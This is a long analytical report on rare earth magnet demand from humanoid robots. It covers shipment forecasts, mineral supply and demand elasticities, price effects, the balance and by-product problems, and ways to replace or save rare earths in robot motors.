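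On these figures, industrial robots will use roughly a hundred times as much magnet as humanoids in 2026. Even if SMM's estimate per industrial robot were ten times too high, industrial robots would still use far more. It would take about 5.6 million humanoids a year to match them. Household robot vacuum cleaners, at 55 grams each, use about 900 tonnes by SMM's numbers, which is also several times as much as humanoids. SMM expects China's electric bicycles and scooters to need 26,779 tonnes, enough for 8 million humanoids. Automation already depends on rare earth magnets, but humanoids so far account for very little of that demand.

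### How many robots?

In February 2024, Goldman Sachs Research quadrupled its estimate of humanoid robot shipments in 2035 to 1.4 million, the number used in the first row of the table above. According to 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, the bank has now raised that estimate to 6.5 million and its 2030 forecast from 256,000 to 890,000. Its 2035 forecast has therefore grown about nineteenfold in roughly three years, a change far larger than any uncertainty about magnet weights or grades.

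Some short-term forecasts have already proved too low. Fortune reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 humanoids in 2026, but by Counterpoint's count the industry had passed that level by the end of September. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the year, and Goldman expects 75,000. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts a little over 510,000 for 2030.

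Longer forecasts rest on assumptions about what robots will be able to do. Nikolic scored more than 830 American occupations on how repetitive, simple, structured and safe the work is, and how little social skill it requires, and judged that humanoids could take over 39% of them. Extending the method to 195 countries gave a similar share nearly everywhere. CRU treats this as evidence that the result is reliable, although scoring jobs by the same criteria everywhere would tend to produce similar shares. It then adjusts for each country's readiness to adopt robots and assumes that a robot lasts seven years. This estimates a potential market, which depends on robots doing the work well enough for employers to want them. IDC found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Factory and warehouse use is growing from a low base. By Counterpoint's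 count, factories made up 13% of the total in the first half of 2026 and warehouses 5%.

Adamas Intelligence, a research firm that follows the magnet trade, expects growth to speed up in factories and warehouses from 2029 and reach households by the mid-2030s. It thinks expectations for the next few years are overstated, but predicts that robots will overtake electric cars as the largest users of NdFeB magnets by 2040. Tesla has announced a goal of a million robots a year without giving a date.

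| Source | Humanoids per year | When |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia and Counterpoint, actual | 13,000–16,000 | 2025 |
| Counterpoint, actual | over 38,000 | January–September 2026 |
| IDC | over 510,000 | 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | 890,000 | 2030 |
| Omdia | over 1 million | Early 2030s |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.5 million | 2035 |
| Bank of America | 10 million | 2035 |
| Adamas | Tens of millions | 2040 |
| CRU, middle scenario | 100 million | 2040 |
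| CRU, middle scenario | 400 million | 2050 |
| Elon Musk | Nearly 1 billion on average | 2030s |

Musk's actual prediction is that at least 10 billion humanoids will exist by 2040. The yearly figure is Alden's conversion.

The number of humanoids forecast for 2030 would barely affect the rare earth market, but the number forecast for 2035 would make them a large source of demand, comparable with electric cars today. By 2040, the robots in CRU's middle scenario would need more than the entire 2024 supply.

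### Ten billion robots, and the other metals in them

Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* compares Musk's prediction with the output of mines and magnet factories. It calculates that 10 billion robots would need 186 years of magnet production at the current rate. Robot output would have to nearly double every year, from 5 million in 2030 to almost 5 billion in 2040, so about half of the robots would be built in the last year. Magnet capacity for robots alone would therefore have to reach 93 times today's total.

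Alden's figures give a lower estimate. At 0.92 kilograms each, 10 billion robots would need about 105 years of NdPr production at the 2024 rate, or between 65 and 146 years across the range of magnet weights. Adamas may assume more magnet per robot, and it used an earlier year as its baseline, when production was probably lower. By either estimate, supplying the metal by 2040 would require an expansion unprecedented in this industry. Adamas calls the outcome unrealistic and expects production to reach less than 1% of what it would require.

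Adamas also expects the number of motors in a humanoid to rise from about 36 towards 78, close to its count of human joints, and magnet use to rise as well. Magnet use might not rise in proportion, because many of the extra motors would presumably go into hands, which Alden says contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets. Better gearing or ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, could also reduce the rare earth needed per robot.

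The same exercise for other materials gives much smaller numbers. The last column scales Adamas's results down to ten million robots.

| Material | Years of current world output for 10 billion robots | Share of one year's output for 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| NdFeB magnets | 186 | 19% |
| Lithium | 14 | 1.4% |
| Graphite | 13 | 1.3% |
| Cobalt | 8 | 0.8% |
| Nickel | 4 | 0.4% |
| Copper | 4 | 0.4% |

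Magnets stand out because the world makes so little magnet material compared with copper or nickel. The battery figures could rise or fall. Adamas assumes batteries with nickel and cobalt, but other common types contain neither. It also estimates that the battery in Tesla's Optimus lasts about eight hours of mixed work, so a robot working around the clock might need two or three packs, with two or three times the lithium.

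Nikolic estimates that a humanoid contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper, mostly in motors and wiring, and 17 to 25 kilograms of aluminium in its frame. Ten million robots would therefore need 40,000 to 80,000 tonnes of copper. S&P Global reports a study in which 10 billion humanoids in operation by 2040 would require 16.5 million tonnes of additional copper. If that is the total for all of them, each would need only 1.65 kilograms, less than half of Nikolic's lower figure. But the study compares it with a projected shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040, so the figure may be for a single year's demand. On either reading, copper would matter at Musk's scale but hardly at all at the scale forecast for 2035.

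Robots also increase demand for chips. Goldman estimates that each humanoid needs semiconductors worth $3,000 to $6,000 or more, many times the value of its rare earths.

### How fast demand would grow

Mines would have much more time to raise output if the industry took twenty years to reach ten million robots instead of five. The IEA reports that demand for the four magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015, or about 7% growth a year. At today's market size, that rate adds roughly 6,000 tonnes of NdPr demand each year. The agency expects demand to rise by another third by 2030, mainly because of electric cars, wind turbines and other electrical equipment, and expects robots and automation to matter more after that. If Goldman's 890,000 humanoids appear in 2030, they will account for only about 3% of the increase.

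Between 2030 and 2035, robots' demand for NdPr would grow by about 1,000 tonnes each year under Goldman's forecast, and by about 1,700 if it reached Bank of America's figure for 2035 from the same starting point. Suppliers have managed that much growth before, though other industries will also need some of the added supply. Going from ten million robots in 2035 to CRU's 100 million in 2040 would increase demand by about 16,500 tonnes each year, nearly three times the past growth in supply, not counting demand from other industries. In Adamas's version of Musk's path, the increase in 2040 alone would be about 25 times all the NdPr sold in 2024.

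## How quickly mines and refineries respond to higher prices

Building 100 million humanoid robots a year would take more NdPr than the world sold in 2024. Whether robot makers could buy that much, and what they would pay, depends on how much more producers supply when the price rises. Economists measure this with the supply elasticity, the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in price. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 10% price rise raises output by 3%. Supply is called "inelastic" when the elasticity is below 1, meaning that output changes by a smaller percentage than the price.

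The elasticity depends on how long producers have had to react. In the short run, they can only work existing mines and plants harder or recycle more scrap. Researchers usually take the short run to be one year, because most mining data are annual. In the long run, companies can also explore, open mines and build refineries. Published long-run figures cover periods of five to twenty years.

### Separating demand from supply

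Comparing past prices with past output usually makes supply look less responsive than it is, because price histories mix changes in demand with changes in supply. If carmakers want more copper, its price and output both rise, and dividing the percentage rise in output by the percentage rise in price gives the supply elasticity. But if copper miners go on strike, output falls while the price rises. The same division then gives a negative number, even though no mine cut output because the price rose.

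Economists at the Banque de France (2025) therefore use only the price changes caused by shifts in demand for one mineral. The usual tool is a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts world economic activity, a metal's output and its price from their values in earlier years. Researchers then sort the prediction errors by the direction in which each variable moved.

| Cause of the surprise | World economic activity | Metal output | Metal price |
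|---|---|---|---|
| A boom in the whole economy | Up | Up | Up |
| New supply, such as a mine opening early | Up | Up | Down |
| Extra demand for this metal alone | Down | Up | Up |

The supply elasticity is the rise in output after extra demand for the metal, divided by the rise in its price. The "down" in the last row is an assumption, made because expensive metal raises costs for its users, which slows the economy a little.

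### Estimates for the major metals

In *Energy Transition Metals*, IMF economists Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022) applied this method to copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium. New mines take so long to open that a short data series would miss them, so they used data going back to 1879 for copper, 1900 for nickel, 1925 for cobalt and 1955 for lithium. They also built known events into the model, such as the 1969 strikes at Canada's two largest nickel companies. When extra demand raised the price of copper by 10%, output rose by 4.0% in the same year and by 8.6% after 20 years. For lithium, the increases were 12.5% and 20.1%.

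To check the assumption about economic activity, they replaced it with the price of cotton. A worldwide boom makes both cotton and lithium more expensive, while a surge in battery orders raises only the price of lithium. The main results held up.

Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, studied 318 individual mines in 43 countries from 2000 to 2019 instead of world totals. The mines produced copper, silver, zinc, lead, nickel, molybdenum, cobalt and the platinum metals. The researchers isolated the demand-driven part of each mineral's price, much as Boer and colleagues had done, and measured how each mine's output changed over the following five years. Simply comparing prices with output gave elasticities of only 0.07 to 0.19. Using only demand-driven price changes, they estimated an elasticity of 0.26 in the same year, which is statistically indistinguishable from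 zero, and 0.52 after one year. Estimates for later years ranged from 0.42 to 0.92.

These figures may understate the response to a lasting price rise, because about half of the typical demand-driven increase had faded after two years. When Vertier and colleagues allowed for this, the five-year elasticity rose to 1.57, though with a wide margin of error. Their data also include few Chinese mines. The estimates are also somewhat uncertain because demand for a single metal caused only a small part of the price movement. Copper's yearly price changes had a standard deviation of 22%, against 3% for the demand-driven part.

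A third set of estimates, from the US Geological Survey, covers 74 minerals. In *Understanding market sensitivity*, Shojaeddini, Alonso and colleagues (2025) used statistical models that also account for influences such as mining costs and technology. They found that the supply of every mineral was inelastic within one year. The table compares results for the four metals that Boer and colleagues studied, with "n.s." marking figures that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

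| Metal | Boer, same year | Boer, after 20 years | Vertier, same year | Vertier, after 5 years | Shojaeddini, short run | Shojaeddini, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 | −0.11 (n.s.) | 2.84 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.07 (n.s.) | 2.16 (n.s.) | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 | – | – | 0.33 | 0.60 |

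Short-run estimates for copper, one of the best-documented metals, differ by a factor of 16. Vertier and colleagues think that estimates based on world totals miss the responses of individual mines and so understate how much supply responds to prices. That may explain part of the gap, but their copper figure is imprecise. All three teams find that, in nearly every case, output responds more over time. Most of the first-year estimates lie between about 0.1 and 0.7, and it would be unwise to rely on a more exact number.

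In *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?*, Capliez, Grekou and colleagues (2026) studied up to 65 minerals with data going back to 1900. They found that output rises with price for all of them in the first year, but generally not by much. Using a moving 50-year window, they also found that this response has weakened over time while price swings have grown. They suggest that long lead times, costly and irreversible investments, and the concentration of production in a few regions may have made supply more rigid.

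The study's starting assumptions came from earlier research, including 182 supply elasticities that average 0.33, so its results partly depend on that research. The study found little sign that depletion has been driving prices. From 1998 to 2020, demand for particular minerals explained 57% of price variation, the general state of the economy 27%, and supply 16%.

### From elasticity to price

Buyers also react to higher prices. The demand elasticity is the percentage change in purchases that follows a 1% rise in price. It is normally negative, so the formula below uses its size without the minus sign. Together, the two elasticities give an approximate price rise:

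percentage price rise = percentage demand shift / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity)

The demand shift is the extra amount that buyers would want at the old price. When the price rises, producers supply part of this amount and buyers cut their purchases by the rest. Suppose demand shifts by 10%, the supply elasticity is 0.3 and the demand elasticity is 0.2. The price rises by 10% / (0.3 + 0.2) = 20%. Producers then supply 6% more and buyers cut their purchases by 4%, which together cover the 10% shift.

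If producers and buyers have several years to adjust, and the elasticities are then 1.0 and 0.8, the same shift raises the price by 10 / 1.8, or about 6%. The first-year spike is therefore more than three times as large as the lasting increase.

For large shifts the approximation breaks down, and it is better to use the version that holds when both elasticities stay constant:

new price / old price = (new demand / old demand)^(1 / (supply elasticity + size of demand elasticity))

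If demand doubles, the price rises by 300% with the short-run values and by about 47% with the long-run values. The simple formula gives increases of 200% and 56%.

The predicted effect of higher demand on lithium prices depends heavily on which supply elasticity is used. Shojaeddini, Alonso and Nassar (2024), in *Estimating price elasticity of demand*, put lithium's demand elasticity at only −0.11, because battery makers can hardly use less of it when its price rises. If this figure is combined with Boer and colleagues' same-year supply elasticity, a 10% upward shift in demand raises the lithium price by 7%. With the US Geological Survey's supply estimate, the same shift raises the price by 23%.

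Both versions of the formula assume that producers have room to expand. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related formula to estimate how prices would change if a foreign supplier stopped exporting to the United States for a year. In its model, output rises with price according to the supply elasticity until all spare capacity is in use. After that, a higher price brings no more metal that year, so only buyers can adjust. With no spare capacity, the supply elasticity in the example above would drop from 0.3 to zero, and a 10% demand shift would raise the price by 50% instead of 20%.

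When demand is very inelastic, the calculated price can be implausibly high. For Chinese cutoffs of four rare earths (samarium, thulium, ytterbium and lutetium), Nassar and colleagues had to cap the price at the point where it would wipe out everything the buying industries earn beyond the cost of their inputs.

### Rare earths and minor metals

Boer and colleagues left out rare earths because the group is too varied, and Vertier and colleagues had too little data on them. Capliez and colleagues included germanium, helium and tungsten, but not rare earths or gallium. Shojaeddini and colleagues give the most direct estimates for the magnet metals. The last two columns apply the simple formula to their figures.

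| Material | Supply elasticity, short run | Supply elasticity, long run | Size of demand elasticity, short run | Size of demand elasticity, long run | Price rise from 10% more demand, short run | Price rise from 10% more demand, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 40% | 12% |
| Dysprosium | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 42% | 11% |
| Terbium | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 37% | 29% |
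| Yttrium | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 50% | 19% |
| Gallium | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 11% | 7% |
| Germanium | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 13% | 5% |
| Tungsten | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 63% | 9% |
| Helium | 0.58 | 2.97 | 0.23 | 1.40 | 12% | 2% |

When neodymium and dysprosium prices rise, supply responds hardly more in the long run than in the first year, while demand becomes seven to nine times more responsive. Nearly all the long-run relief therefore comes from users buying less.

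The supply figures for rare earths may be unreliable. There is no long record of world neodymium or dysprosium production, so the researchers estimated it from total rare earth output and the typical composition of known deposits. They estimated consumption from the typical composition of each product. Errors in these estimates carry over into the elasticities. China also dominated production for much of the period and set official quotas for its mines, so past output partly reflects what the government allowed.

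At a long-run elasticity of 0.20, permanently doubling the price would raise neodymium output by only about 15%. Yet total rare earth output grew sixfold between 1994 and 2025. An elasticity measures only the response to price, and output also grew because companies opened new mines and found cheaper ways to process ore, and because Chinese policy favoured the industry. Steady, predictable growth in demand would probably increase output more than 0.20 implies.

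Even so, the table gives a rough idea of how a robot boom would affect prices. Building ten million humanoids a year would raise demand for NdPr about 11% above 2024 sales, and demand for heavy rare earths about 12%. If all that demand arrived within a single year, the price of neodymium would rise about 44% and the price of dysprosium about 50%. The rare earths in one robot, now worth about $90, would cost roughly $40 more, or about $12 more if the market had time to adjust.

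A sudden jump to 100 million robots would roughly double NdPr demand. The constant-elasticity version gives a price about 18 times as high if this happened in one year, or 2.3 times as high in the long run. Nobody has seen neodymium demand double in a year, so the 18-fold figure only shows how sensitive the price is to the speed of growth.

### How long new capacity takes

The quickest way to produce more is to use idle equipment. Where Nassar and colleagues had no capacity data, they assumed that each country's highest output of the past five years was 80% of its capacity, and that producers need six months to reach full capacity. Under these assumptions, a country producing at its five-year high could raise output by 25%, but any further increase would require new mines or plants.

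New mines usually take a decade or more to develop, and up to 20 years according to Vertier and colleagues. Before building, a company has to drill to measure the deposit's size and grade, test how to process the ore, obtain permits and raise money. The five-year estimates from Vertier and colleagues therefore mostly measure changes in output from existing mines. The 20-year estimates from Boer and colleagues are more likely to include new mines.

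A rare earth separation plant usually takes several years to bring into production, even though it doesn't require finding a new deposit. Ores differ in their mix of elements and impurities, so engineers first have to design and test a process for the particular ore. Permits can be slow because the waste may contain thorium and uranium. After construction, operators fill long rows of tanks and wait for the concentration in each to settle, and a disturbance in one tank spreads to its neighbours. Magnet makers then test the product before they rely on it. If the existing separation plants are full, mining more ore does not increase the supply of NdPr.

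Even existing mines don't all respond equally fast. Vertier and colleagues found that one year after a price rise, mines with a single owner had responded more strongly than jointly owned ones, probably because one company can decide more quickly. Mines close to armed conflict responded less, as did producers of minerals whose output is concentrated in a few mines. Rare earth output is also concentrated, so it may respond weakly too, though none of the minerals studied was a rare earth.

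Investors also have to believe that the price will still be high when the mine opens. Allen and Sethi (2025), in *Unpacking Mineral Markets*, identify volatile prices and overcapacity as threats to new mineral projects. Mining Weekly's *Oversupplied rare earths market faces uneven investment trends* (2025) reported that supply exceeded demand and that the US government had promised one domestic producer a price well above the market price. A company planning a mine for 2036 would have to choose among robot forecasts that differ more than a hundredfold, because if it waited until the robots were on sale, its metal would arrive a decade late.

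### Lithium in 2017

In 2017, unexpected demand for electric car batteries more than doubled the price of lithium. Output rose by over 80% in the same year, according to Boer and colleagues. That is an elasticity of roughly 0.8, between their own same-year estimate of 1.25 and the US Geological Survey's estimate of 0.33. If the price doubled, output would rise by about 138% with the higher estimate and 26% with the lower one.

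The comparison is not a fully independent test, because Boer and colleagues' model assumes that battery demand was the largest cause of the 2017 price rise. This assumption lowered the elasticities they estimated. They also measured lithium as ore, and miners can dig up ore faster than chemical plants can refine it for batteries.

Cobalt's price rose by 70% in the same year, also because of batteries. With Boer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.33, that increase would raise output by only about 19%.

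Lithium had a much bigger price boom in 2021 and 2022, then prices collapsed as new supply arrived. A shortage caused by slow construction can turn into a glut, which hurts the companies that built the new mines and makes later investors more cautious.

Rare earth supply would probably respond more slowly than lithium did. Companies mine lithium as a main product in several countries, and some of it comes from underground brine. Lithium also doesn't have to be separated from nearly identical metals. Restrictions on Chinese exports played a large part in the rare earth price spike of 2010 to 2012, so that spike is a less useful guide to how mines respond to growing demand.

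Boer and colleagues also modelled a longer boom, in which the world moves to net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. Over two decades, total lithium consumption rises more than twentyfold and cobalt sixfold. Real prices of nickel, cobalt and lithium rise several hundred percent above 2020 levels and stay near historical peaks for about a decade. These increases are probably too large, because the model assumes that higher prices don't reduce consumption. If magnet metals followed a similar course, robot makers would face many years of high prices, but output would keep growing throughout.

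### By-products

A higher price does less to raise output of a by-product such as gallium. A refinery dissolves bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina, which smelters turn into aluminium. Some of the gallium in the bauxite dissolves too and builds up as the refinery reuses the liquid.

Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 4.5 tonnes of bauxite, which contains about 225 grams of gallium at 50 grams per tonne. At assumed prices of $500 a kilogram for gallium and $2,500 a tonne for aluminium, the gallium would be worth about $110 even if the refinery recovered all of it. Doubling the gallium price would raise the value of the combined output by only about 4%. Shojaeddini and colleagues estimate a long-run supply elasticity of 0.39 for aluminium, so the industry would increase its output of aluminium, and of the gallium that comes with it, by less than 2%.

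Evidence from mines fits this reasoning. Most of the mines that Vertier and colleagues studied produce more than one mineral. Output of the secondary minerals responded to the price of the mine's main product but did not detectably respond to their own price. By weight, most of the cobalt, lead, molybdenum and silver in these data came as by-products.

Producers can still expand quickly if they have been throwing most of the by-product away. The world mines roughly 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which at the average grade contains about 20,000 tonnes of gallium. Gallium output in 2025 was 900 tonnes. Companies could therefore produce several times as much by fitting recovery equipment to more refineries, without mining more bauxite. This may be why gallium's short-run elasticity in the table, 0.40, is higher than neodymium's. By contrast, miners already recover most of the rhodium,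 which comes mostly from platinum mines. Shojaeddini and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of rhodium's mine supply is 0.03 in the short run and 0.06 in the long run.

Producers can therefore easily increase output of a by-product until every suitable plant recovers it, after which further increases are very hard. A supply elasticity estimated while most gallium goes to waste would be far too high once plants recover nearly all of it. Helium from natural gas has a similar limit.

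### The balance problem

Rare earths have a related difficulty, which the industry calls the balance problem. Each ore contains a fixed mix of metals, which rarely matches what customers want. In an ore similar to the one at Mountain Pass, cerium makes up about 49% of the rare earths, lanthanum 33%, NdPr 16%, and dysprosium a few hundredths of a percent. Supplying the 9,200 tonnes of NdPr for ten million robots from such an ore would mean mining about 57,500 tonnes of rare earths, including 28,000 tonnes of cerium and 19,000 tonnes of lanthanum that robots don't need.

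At 2025 prices, a tonne of mixed oxides with these proportions would yield about $11,000 worth of NdPr and $1,200 worth of cerium and lanthanum. If cerium and lanthanum became worthless, an 11% rise in the price of NdPr would make up for the lost revenue. The surplus also needn't cost much to handle, because producers can often remove cerium early instead of paying to purify it. For light rare earths, then, the balance problem raises the price of NdPr somewhat but doesn't stop mines from producing more.

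Shojaeddini and colleagues found supply elasticities of 0.02 for mined cerium and lanthanum, consistent with miners paying little attention to the price of either. But they derived each element's output from the total, so the low estimates are partly a product of their method.

The supply of heavy rare earths is harder to match to demand. The same 57,500 tonnes would probably yield less than 30 tonnes of dysprosium, while ten million robots would need heavy rare earths equivalent to about 570 tonnes of dysprosium. Expanding a mine of this type could therefore relieve a shortage of NdPr but would barely reduce a shortage of heavy rare earths. Reducing that shortage would mainly require mining ores richer in dysprosium, such as ion-adsorption clays, or making magnets with less of it.

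## What can replace or save rare earths in robot motors

Robot makers can reduce their need for newly mined rare earths by buying magnets that contain less of the scarce metals, swapping one rare earth for another, using a different type of magnet, redesigning joints to need a smaller magnet or none, or recycling old magnets. Some methods save only the heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium. Others also save neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), which a robot boom would exhaust at about the same number of robots as the heavy rare earths.

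### Less dysprosium in each magnet

A magnet consists of many tiny crystal grains. When a hot magnet is exposed to an opposing magnetic field, a grain usually starts to lose its magnetisation at its surface, so dysprosium is most useful there. The traditional method mixes dysprosium into the molten alloy, which spreads it through the whole grain. Dysprosium in the middle of a grain gives little protection and takes the place of neodymium, which would make the magnet stronger.

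In grain-boundary diffusion, the manufacturer makes a magnet with little or no heavy rare earth, then coats it with dysprosium or terbium and heats it. The metal spreads inwards along the grain boundaries and forms a protective shell around each grain. The trade magazine Magnetics Business & Technology (2022) says the metal reaches a depth of about 5 millimetres and puts the saving in heavy rare earths at "often more than 70%". Smith (2018), in *Three Essays on Substitution in Clean Energy Applications*, surveyed 22 experts from the magnet and wind turbine industries and reports a saving of 40 to 50%. The depth limit matters more for the thick magnets in wind turbines than for the thinner ones in robot joints.

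The finished magnet performs as well as before, but the process takes extra time, labour and expensive equipment. The Japanese company Sumitomo developed it in 2002, and few manufacturers used it until dysprosium became very expensive in 2011. One of Smith's experts estimated that more than 75% of the industry had since adopted it. The process saves no NdPr, because NdPr replaces the dysprosium.

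Manufacturers can also grind the powder more finely, since smaller grains resist opposing magnetic fields better, or sell the customer a less heat-resistant grade. Smith's experts said that some wind turbine makers found they had been buying higher-grade magnets than they needed. Siemens cooled its generators so that it could use a lower grade. A robot maker that switched from SH magnets to H magnets, one grade lower, would use a third less dysprosium.

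Cutting waste in the factory saves every metal in the magnet. One expert told Smith that Chinese companies had narrowed their saws from about 1 millimetre to 0.4. Others said that 70 to 85% of the material used to make small magnets now ends up in them, up from 30 to 60%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a kilogram of magnets takes about 1.3 kilograms of alloy, down from 2.2.

Smith also asked five experts how much further dysprosium use could fall within five years, starting from a magnet with 4% dysprosium. They expected a cut of about 18% from better technology alone, 43% if heavy rare earth prices doubled permanently, and 55% if prices rose elevenfold. Price rises beyond the first doubling therefore add little. The 4% starting point is about what an SH magnet contained before grain-boundary diffusion, so these cuts mostly overlap with the halving that Alden's robot estimates already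 include. Subtracting them from those estimates would count most of the savings twice.

Terbium can replace dysprosium, and one kilogram of it replaces 2.5 kilograms. At average 2025 oxide prices, terbium costs 4.2 times as much per kilogram, so the same heat protection is about 1.7 times as expensive. The magnet is also slightly stronger, because the smaller amount of terbium leaves more room for NdPr. The swap needs no new technology, but it can do little to relieve a general shortage of heavy rare earths. The world sold only 800 tonnes of terbium in 2024, enough to replace 2,000 tonnes of dysprosium, and existing customers were already using it.

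### Why a joint is harder than a car

A robot holding a box at arm's length needs torque, or turning force, at the shoulder, although the shoulder isn't moving. Its motor does no mechanical work, so all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Two relations describe the problem:

torque = k × current

heat = resistance × current²

The constant k depends on the magnets' strength and the motor's design. If weaker magnets halve k, the motor needs twice the current for the same torque and gives off four times the heat. With a third of the magnetic force, it gives off nine times the heat, unless the designer makes the motor bigger.

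According to *High Torque Density PCB Axial Flux Permanent Magnet Motor for Micro Robots* (2025), robot actuators often work at or near a standstill. The paper's small motor produced 158 millinewton-metres of torque at standstill, but heat limited its sustained torque to 23.4 millinewton-metres, about 15% as much.

A car motor produces most of its torque while the car is moving, and brakes can hold the car on a hill. A car also has room for liquid cooling. Robot joints could have brakes too, but these add weight and don't help while the robot makes small movements to keep its balance.

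Extra weight also does more harm in a robot. A heavier elbow motor gives the shoulder more to lift and the legs more to carry. IDTechEx, a research firm that has analysed more than 50 humanoids, estimates that a typical one has 31 actuators, not counting the hands, and that actuators make up about 56% of its weight.

Hands have the least room for motors. humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) describes hands in which motors in the forearm pull the fingers by tendons. The forearm has more space than the hand, but it is still small. Alden expects hands to be among the last parts of a robot to switch away from motors with NdFeB magnets. Since hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, a maker could keep NdFeB magnets there and still save most of the rare earths.

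### Magnets without rare earths

Ferrite, a ceramic made mostly of iron oxide, is the cheapest alternative and already sells in large quantities. Its magnetic force is a third or less of a rare earth magnet's, according to Drives & Controls (2026). It also holds its direction of magnetisation much less firmly. *Unveiling potential candidates for rare-earth-free permanent magnet and magnetocaloric effect applications* (2025), a search for new iron-nitrogen magnets, lists the energy that ties the magnetisation to the crystal as 0.03 megajoules per cubic metre for ferrite and 5 for NdFeB. However, ferrite resists opposing fields better as it warms up, so it needs no dysprosium.

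The car parts maker Astemo has designed a ferrite car motor that is about 30% larger and heavier than one with neodymium magnets, rather than three times as heavy, according to its *Driving a sustainable future with rare-earth-free motors*. Astemo cuts slots into the iron of the rotor, the part that turns, so that magnetic fields pass through it more easily in some directions than in others. The rotor turns to line up with the field from the coils, as a nail turns towards a magnet, and this adds to the torque from the ferrite. The company plans to sell the motor from 2030.

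Alden also uses a figure of 30% and thinks ferrite could probably work in most robot joints. But Astemo's motor is a car motor with coils immersed in oil. A joint that holds still without such cooling might need a bigger increase.

Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid has 34 kilograms of actuators, and assume that motors make up half of that weight. Making every motor 30% heavier would add about 5 kilograms. Changing only half of the motors, by weight, would add 2.5 kilograms, or about 4% of the robot's weight, not counting any material added to strengthen the legs. A warehouse robot could probably tolerate this, with somewhat shorter battery life and lower speed.

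Companies have already switched to magnets without rare earths in some uses where weight matters less. *Novel indicators for the quantification of resilience in critical material supply chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017) reports that several makers of audio and factory automation equipment had almost completely replaced NdFeB with such magnets about two years after the 2010 crisis. According to Machine Design's *Integrated Actuation is Key to Affordable Humanoids*, the German company Ziehl-Abegg has built an elevator motor with ferrite magnets, and the motor was a runner-up for an industrial prize in April 2026.

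Iron nitride, a compound of two cheap and plentiful elements, might avoid the weight penalty. At a trade show in January 2026, Niron Magnetics and the motor company Bimotal showed prototype motors with iron nitride magnets, meant for electric cars and robot actuators. S&P Global's *Niron Magnetics and Bimotal team up for rare-earth-free EV motors* describes their aim as matching existing motors "without performance trade-offs". The prototypes are weak evidence that they have achieved this. A robot maker would want to know how much torque the motor can hold, for how long, and at what temperature the magnets start to fail.

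Researchers are also searching for new magnets by computer. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) identifies a compound of zinc and iron. Its calculated maximum energy product, a measure of how much magnetic energy a given volume can supply, is 264 kilojoules per cubic metre. The paper compares this with about 350 for the best magnets in practical use. But 264 is an ideal figure, so it is fairer to compare it with the 446 that rare earth magnets can reach in ideal conditions, which makes the compound about 60% as strong. The compound is also only "semi-hard", meaning that it would lose its magnetisation more easily than a good permanent magnet. Even if it works, somebody still has to develop a way to make it by the tonne.

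### Gears, and motors without magnets

Gears let a small motor do the work of a large one:

joint torque = motor torque × gear ratio × gear efficiency

Higher gearing reduces the torque a motor has to supply, so the motor can be smaller. If a knee needs 100 newton-metres and the gears lose nothing, the motor has to supply 12.5 newton-metres with 8:1 gearing. With 100:1 gearing it has to supply only 1, though it must spin 12.5 times as fast. The magnets shrink with the motor, which saves both NdPr and dysprosium. Humanoids at the highly geared end of Alden's range need 56% less magnet material than those at the other end.

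According to humanoid.guide, designers typically use gear ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 in a robot's arms but only 5:1 to 10:1 in its legs. Highly geared joints are stiff, and an outside push can hardly turn the motor. A leg with low gearing gives way a little when the foot hits the ground, which protects the gears and helps the robot balance. High ratios also require precision gears, which add to the cost. According to Alden, the choice depends on local prices. Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply and so save on gears, while Western companies spend more on gears to save on magnets. If magnets became expensive in China too, its robot makers could copy the proven Western design.

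Better design can also get more torque out of each kilogram. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) describes an actuator with a rated torque of 37.4 newton-metres per kilogram, about 68% more than a widely used commercial model. In simulation, it produced a jump of 1.01 metres, compared with 0.93 for the commercial model. The gain in torque per kilogram is larger than the weight penalty Astemo gives for ferrite, which suggests that some of today's robots could switch to better-designed ferrite actuators without getting heavier. But a lighter actuator doesn't necessarily contain less magnet material, and a company that can build a better actuator may prefer to keep the extra performance.

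Motors can also work without permanent magnets. Coils in these motors create the whole magnetic field, either by driving current through windings in the rotor or by pulling on shaped iron. Creating the field takes current even when the robot is only holding a position, so these motors run hotter and drain the battery faster. Alden considers them unlikely in robots for that reason.

### What cars could free up

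Magnet-free motors suit cars much better than robots, and every car that uses one leaves more rare earth metal for robots. Replacing half of the magnet motors in the electric cars sold in 2025 with magnet-free ones would have freed enough heavy rare earth for about 13 million humanoids a year, but enough NdPr for only about 4 million. Carmakers can therefore do much more to ease a shortage of dysprosium than a shortage of NdPr.

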